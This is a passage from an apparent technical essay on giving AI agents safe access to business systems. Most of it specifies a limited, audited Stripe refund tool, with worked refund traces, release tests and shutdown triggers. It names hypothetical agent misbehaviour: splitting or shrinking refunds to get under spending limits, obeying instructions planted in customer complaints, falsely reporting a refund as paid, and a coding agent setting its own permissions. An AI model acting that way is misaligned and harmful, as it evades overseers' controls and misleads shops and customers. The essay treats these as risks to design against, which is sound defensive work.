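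Other controls are harder to apply. The agent usually has all the permissions of its login, and its clicks contain little information for an enforcement point to check. If the page freezes after the agent clicks "Pay", it can't attach its own idempotency key to make a retry safe.

An organisation can reduce some of these risks by giving the agent its own account. A view-only account is the safest, which is why the ladder's first rung allows only reading. If the order system supports a refund limit for each account, the shop could set the agent's at $20 and have staff approve each refund before the final click. I think this is a reasonable stopgap for a system that will never get an API. But a 59.1% success rate means about four tasks in ten fail, and a task that fails halfway through a form may leave a live record partly changed.

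### Can agents write the missing integrations?

The other reply is that coding agents can now build the interfaces themselves. Wu and colleagues tried something close to this with ANIS, a program that collects possible operations from an installed application and turns them into commands for agents. It keeps a command only if it can verify the command's lasting effect, and it pairs settings that an agent can change with commands for reading them back.

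DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 68.5% of 368 tasks with the applications' own programming interfaces and 72.3% with the new commands. When ANIS also combined commands to match whole goals, the figure rose to 74.5%. These gains were modest, but the basic commands cut the number of tokens, the units of text that the model processes, by about 73%. With CLI-Anything, another way of generating commands, the agents completed only 17.4% of the tasks, so a generated interface can be much worse than the existing one.

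ANIS can check its combined commands by running them on a fresh file and comparing the result. The equivalent for a company's order system is a test environment, which a system without an API may well lack too. An agent that builds an integration without a test environment has to try each operation on real orders to learn what it does.

Suppose an agent writes a wrapper for a shop's old stock system, and the shop closes every other route for agents. Without any change to the old system, the wrapper can offer a few narrow operations, check who is calling, apply limits and keep a log. But if the old system fails to reply, the wrapper can't determine whether the change took effect any more than the agent could. It can save an earlier value and write it back later, but it can't recall stock that has already left on a lorry. Existing products and research also cover undo less than these other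 functions.

| What is missing | If the agent uses the screen | If an agent writes a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Documented operations | The agent can often manage without them | It can write them, but someone should check them |
| Stable identifiers | Only those the page shows | Only those the system already keeps |
| Scoped access | Usually everything the login permits | Narrow, if agents have no other route |
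| Test environment | Still missing | Still missing |
| Idempotent writes | Only if the page blocks repeats | Blocks repeats of finished calls, but can't settle a lost reply |
| Status queries | The agent can search the page, which may lag | Only if the old system can report the outcome |
| Logs | Often name only the account holder | Can name the user and the agent |
| Undo | Whatever the page offers people | Can restore some saved values, but not outside effects |
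| An owner | Still missing | Still missing |

The last row covers the need for somebody to decide what the wrapper may do, hold its credentials and repair it when the stock system changes. A coding agent can write the repair, but if it also chose the wrapper's permissions, it would be setting the limits on other agents and possibly on itself. A manager who knows the stock system should choose the permissions, but many old systems are still running after the people who knew them have left.

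Integrations that are quick to build could make this harder. If a team can produce a wrapper in an afternoon, a company may soon have hundreds, and each one without an owner is another ungoverned API of the kind reported in Salesforce's survey. It makes more sense to bring operations up to standard one at a time. For the shop, that might mean adding idempotency keys and a narrow token to refunds this month, while keeping agents' access to the stock system read-only.

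## A full specification for a refund tool

Refunds are a sensible operation for the shop to bring up to standard first, because staff already know the rules and most refunds are small. The specification below is for version 3.2 of `issue_refund`, which the head of customer support owns, at a shop that takes payments through Stripe. The amounts and time limits are illustrative and would be different for a shop that sells sofas, for example.

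| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Return money for an order that was lost or arrived damaged. Never use it for goodwill payments, changes of mind or payments that a customer is disputing through her bank. |
| Identity | The shop supplies the authority to pay. A delegated token, valid for five minutes, names the signed-in customer, the agent and the order. The Stripe key stays in the function's code. |
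| Inputs | The model supplies `order_id`, `amount` in dollars, `reason` and, for damage, `photo_id`. Code checks that the order is the customer's, that it was due within the last 60 days and that the photo belongs to it. Code also supplies the payment number, currency and idempotency key. |
| Limits | Per order: one refund, up to the amount paid. Per customer: $300 in 30 days. All agents together: $2,000 a day. |
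| Approvals | Up to $100: none. From $100.01 to $300: one member of staff, within 30 minutes. Above $300: staff handle the refund without this tool. |
| Logging | For every call, including refusals: time, tool version, customer, agent, permission, inputs, sources, each check, approver, key, Stripe's refund number and final status. Keep for 18 months. Never log tokens or card details. |
| Errors | Every reply states whether the refund took effect (`yes`, `no` or `unknown`) and what to do next. After a timeout, repeat with the same key. After ten minutes, pass the case to staff. |
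| Reversal | None that the agent can use. Staff may try to cancel at once, but should assume that the money has gone. |

The enforcement point should read its limits from the same file as this document. Otherwise, somebody will eventually raise a limit in the code and leave the old figure in the specification.

The refund amount is the riskiest value the model still chooses. The tool could take an item number instead and look up the price, but then it couldn't refund $15 on a scratched table the customer wants to keep.

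### What Stripe checks and what it leaves to the shop

Stripe already enforces part of this specification. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can make several partial refunds against one charge, but their total can't exceed the charge. The money can go only to the original payment method, so an injected instruction can't send it to a stranger's card. Amazon has let merchants refund more than the original charge, by up to 15% or $75, whichever is less. The shop's function should therefore check the total itself, in case the shop changes payment company.

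A Stripe key can have much narrower permissions than the token in the PocketOS case. Stripe lets a business give a restricted key read access, write access or neither for each kind of resource. But those settings don't include a dollar amount, so the shop's code has to enforce the $2,000 daily limit.

Stripe's *API keys* recommends tagging a key that belongs to an autonomous agent. The tag triggers default approval rules that cover refunds, so a reviewer might have to approve even the smallest ones. In this design, the shop leaves the key untagged because ordinary code holds it and applies the shop's own approval rule. Leaving it untagged removes a second safeguard, so a shop without its own approval step should use the tag. Checkout.com's *Configure account rules* describes a middle option, in which a business requires approval only for refunds above an amount it chooses.

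The shop could also connect its agent to Stripe's MCP server instead of using the function. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists refunds among the actions that a person must confirm. But the agent would make refunds through `stripe_api_write`, a general tool that can also create coupons and cancel subscriptions, which aren't on that list. A policy that allowed refunds by tool name would allow those actions too.

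The general tool would also let the model choose Stripe's reason code. Stripe's *Create a refund* permits three: a duplicate charge, fraud or a customer's request. Choosing fraud adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. The shop's function always sends `requested_by_customer` and stores "lost" or "damaged" separately, so the model can't block a customer by choosing the wrong code.

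Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* presents a simpler refund agent, built with the Portia framework. A model compares the customer's email with a written policy, and code pauses to ask a person before every call to `create_refund`. Asking every time is reasonable for a small shop. But the agent refunds the customer's most recent payment, which may not be the one she wrote about. Stripe's MCP server also no longer lists a tool named `create_refund`, so if a developer reused the code today, a pause tied to that name might never happen.

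### A $40 refund

On Monday, customer 4127 reports that a $40 bowl from her $95 order arrived broken. She has had no other refund in the past 30 days, and the shop's agents have paid out $610 so far that day.

| Time | Check or message | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The model requests $40 on order 718203, with the reason "damaged" and photo p-207 | Call c-801, inputs, version, customer's message as source |
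| | The tool is on, and the arguments fit the schema | Pass |
| | The token is valid and names the customer, the agent and this order | Pass, with both principals and the expiry time |
| | The order is hers and recent, the photo belongs to it, and there is no dispute | Pass |
| | The order has no earlier refund, and 40 ≤ 95 | Pass |
| | 40 ≤ 100 | No approval needed |
| | Customer: 0 + 40 ≤ 300. Day: 610 + 40 = 650 ≤ 2,000 | Reservation of $40, key `refund-718203-1` |
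| 10:02:01 | The function asks Stripe to refund 4,000 cents | Attempt 1 |
| 10:02:02 | Stripe returns a refund number and the status `succeeded` | Refund number, $40 spent |
| 10:02:03 | The function looks up the refund, and the amount matches | Match |
| 10:02:04 | The agent tells the customer that $40 is on its way to her card and may take 5 to 10 business days | Reply, end of call |

### A $90 refund that exceeds the daily total

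At 17:40 the same day, customer 5310 asks for a refund on a $90 parcel that never arrived. The agents have now paid out $1,940.

| Time | Check or message | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40:00 | The model requests $90 on order 722915, with the reason "lost" | Call c-958, inputs, version, customer's message as source |
| | The tool is on, and the arguments fit the schema | Pass |
| | The token is valid and names the customer, the agent and this order | Pass, with both principals and the expiry time |
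| | The order is hers and recent, the courier has no record of delivery, and there is no dispute | Pass |
| | The order has no earlier refund, and 90 ≤ 90 | Pass |
| | 90 ≤ 100 | No approval needed |
| | Customer: 0 + 90 ≤ 300. Day: 1,940 + 90 = 2,030 > 2,000 | Fail on the daily limit, no reservation |
| 17:40:01 | The function sends the case to staff and blocks further agent refunds on the order | Case number, block |
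| | The tool returns `took_effect: "no"` and `next: "staff"` | Result |
| 17:40:02 | The agent tells the customer that a colleague will review her refund by noon tomorrow | Reply, end of call |

Without the block, the model could try again with $60, which would bring the total to exactly $2,000. The tool's reply also leaves out how much of the budget remains, so the model can't use that figure to choose a smaller refund. If staff pay the $90 themselves, it counts towards the order's and the customer's limits but not the agents' daily total.

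### A $180 refund that times out after approval

On Tuesday, customer 4127 reports that her $180 lamp arrived broken. Her 30-day refund total is $40, and the agents have paid out $420 so far that day.

| Time | Check or message | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The model requests $180 on order 640917, with the reason "damaged" and photo p-311 | Call c-1033, inputs, version, customer's message as source |
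| | The tool is on, and the arguments fit the schema | Pass |
| | The token is valid and names the customer, the agent and this order | Pass, with an expiry time of 15:05 |
| | The order is hers and recent, the photo belongs to it, and there is no dispute | Pass |
| | The order has no earlier refund, and 180 ≤ 180 | Pass |
| | 180 > 100 | Hold until 15:30 |
| 15:00:01 | A reviewer sees the photo, the exact request, the earlier $40 refund and a warning that the shop can't take the money back | Approval request |
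| 15:00:02 | The agent tells the customer that a colleague is checking | Reply |
| 15:07:00 | The reviewer approves | staff-12, exact arguments |
| 15:07:01 | The host gets a new token, and the function repeats every check on the tool, order and arguments | Pass, new expiry time |
| | Customer: 40 + 180 = 220 ≤ 300. Day: 420 + 180 = 600 ≤ 2,000 | Use of approval, reservation of $180, key `refund-640917-1` |
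| 15:07:02 | The function asks Stripe to refund 18,000 cents | Attempt 1 |
| 15:07:32 | No reply has come after 30 seconds | Outcome unknown, reservation stays |
| 15:07:33 | The agent tells the customer that the shop is confirming her refund | Reply |
| 15:07:47 | The function sends the same request with the same key | Attempt 2 |
| 15:07:48 | Stripe returns a refund number and marks the reply as a repeat | First attempt worked, $180 spent |
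| 15:07:49 | The function looks up the order's refunds and finds one, for $180 | Match |
| 15:07:50 | The agent tells the customer that $180 is on its way | Reply, end of call |

The second attempt needs no new approval because it repeats an operation that staff-12 has already approved. But the repeat must be exact. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe returns an error if the amount or any other detail has changed.

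A 409 error can mean that the first request is still running, so the function should wait and repeat it with the same key. Stripe also saves 500 errors under the key, so after a 500 the function should look for the refund in Stripe's records instead of repeating the request, and treat an empty result as "unknown".

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* also gives a deadline for retries. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, so a business that still doesn't know the outcome by then should check its records and, if necessary, contact Stripe, rather than retry with the old key or a new one. The shop's ten-minute limit brings in a person long before that.

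### Why the shop may not get the money back

Payment companies can do little to reverse a mistaken refund. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says businesses have a "very short window" to cancel a card refund, and can do so only from the dashboard. The API can cancel a refund only in less common cases, such as when Stripe is still waiting for the customer's bank details. Adyen's *Can I reverse a refund?* says refunds are final. Checkout.com's *Can a refund be canceled or voided?* says refunds can't be canceled, though the company's support team may be able to reverse one after it clears.

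Fintoc, another payment company, deliberately leaves some actions out of its MCP server but includes refunds, partly because a business can cancel them while they are pending. That is a fair reason if someone notices a mistaken refund in time, but cancellation doesn't help once the refund has arrived.

Stripe and Checkout.com suggest charging the customer again after a mistaken refund. The new charge compensates for the refund but doesn't undo it, and the customer may refuse or dispute it. Under the specification, staff should therefore explain the mistake and send her a payment link, and the agent should be forbidden from charging her saved card.

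The shop could add its own undo by holding each refund in a queue for an hour before sending it to Stripe. Customers would hardly notice, since the money often takes days to appear. The agent would have to describe the refund as queued, and the function would have to check again for a dispute before sending it.

Refunds can also fail after they seem to have worked. If the customer has closed her account, her bank may return the money to Stripe, which can take up to 30 days. The shop then has to pay her another way. It should listen for Stripe's `refund.failed` event and give the case to staff, because a second refund to the same closed account would probably fail too.

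A customer may also report a refund as missing when it went through. If a business refunds a card soon after the purchase, the original charge may disappear from the customer's statement, with no separate credit. The agent can see in Stripe's record when this has happened and explain it instead of requesting another refund.

### Tests before release

Most of these tests don't need a model. A developer can call the function directly with the worst arguments she can think of, using Stripe's sandbox, where refunds move no real money. *Testing and Scenarios*, from the payment company Tyro, describes a sandbox whose response depends on the refund amount, so a developer can trigger a decline by entering the right number.

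The shop should release the tool only if it passes all of these:

- A $40 request produces one refund of 4,000 cents.
- $100 goes through, while $100.01 waits for approval.
- Another customer's order, a disputed payment and a missing photo each produce a refusal.
- When two requests compete for the last $50 of a budget, only one succeeds.
- After a lost reply or a host crash, repeating the request produces no second refund.
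- A call fails if its approval has expired or its amount has changed since approval.
- A refund that fails weeks after succeeding reaches a member of staff.
- Someone who didn't build the tool can explain a refund from the log alone.

The shop then needs a smaller set of tests with the real model. Testers can put instructions in complaints and photos to see whether the agent follows them, refuse a refund to see whether the agent tries to split it into smaller ones, and check that the agent never reports a refund as paid when the outcome is unknown. These tests give less certainty because the model may respond differently next time.

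A sandbox can't reproduce every delay at a real bank, so for the first few weeks the shop could require approval for every refund and cap the daily total at $200.

### Switching the tool off

The off switch is a setting that the enforcement point reads before every call. Anyone in customer support should be able to turn the tool off, but only its owner should turn it back on. Stripe's documentation explains how to withdraw access, while the shop has to decide when. Its triggers might be these:

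| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Stripe has an agent refund that is missing from the shop's log | Turn off the tool and expire its key |
| Stripe reports an attempt to use the key from an unknown server | Turn off the tool and expire its key |
| An order has two agent refunds | Turn off the tool |
| The tool's definition differs from the approved one | Turn off the tool until the owner reviews it |
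| The software can't write to the log | Refuse all refunds until it can |
| Agents pay out more than $1,000 in an hour | Turn off the tool until staff have checked the refunds |
| Five refunds have unknown outcomes at once | Start no new refunds until staff settle them |
| A reviewer approves a planted bad request | Send refunds above $100 to staff, outside the tool |

One blocked call shouldn't turn the tool off, or anyone could stop refunds for everyone by putting a prompt injection in a complaint. A surge of legitimate requests after a sale could still trip the hourly limit, but staff can issue refunds themselves while they investigate.

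In an emergency, staff should expire the Stripe key and not just rotate it, because a business that rotates a key in the dashboard can leave the old one working for up to seven days. The shop also needs a separate read-only key. With a single key, turning off refunds would also stop the function from checking what happened to a refund that timed out. Turning the tool off should cancel any waiting approvals but leave those lookups running.

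### A shorter specification for a read-only tool

Most of an agent's tools only read data, and a team that had to write a full specification for each one would probably start copying and pasting. `get_my_refund_status`, for example, changes nothing, so it needs no idempotency key, spending limit, reversal plan or approval. Its error section can be one line that permits a few retries.

Identity and inputs matter as much as before, because a wrong customer number would disclose someone else's refund. The full specification could be this short:

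| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell a customer where her refund is |
| Identity and inputs | Customer from the session, no arguments |
| Limits | Her last five refunds, with amount, date and status only; 20 calls an hour |
| Logging | Time, customer, agent and refund numbers, without the results |
| Errors | Retry up to three times, then pass to staff |

Developers should restore the missing parts of the specification if the tool starts to do more. If it can search every customer's refunds or send results to an outside address, a mistake could disclose data that nobody can take back. The tool would then need an approval rule and a much tighter limit on records, even though it still changes nothing in the shop's database.
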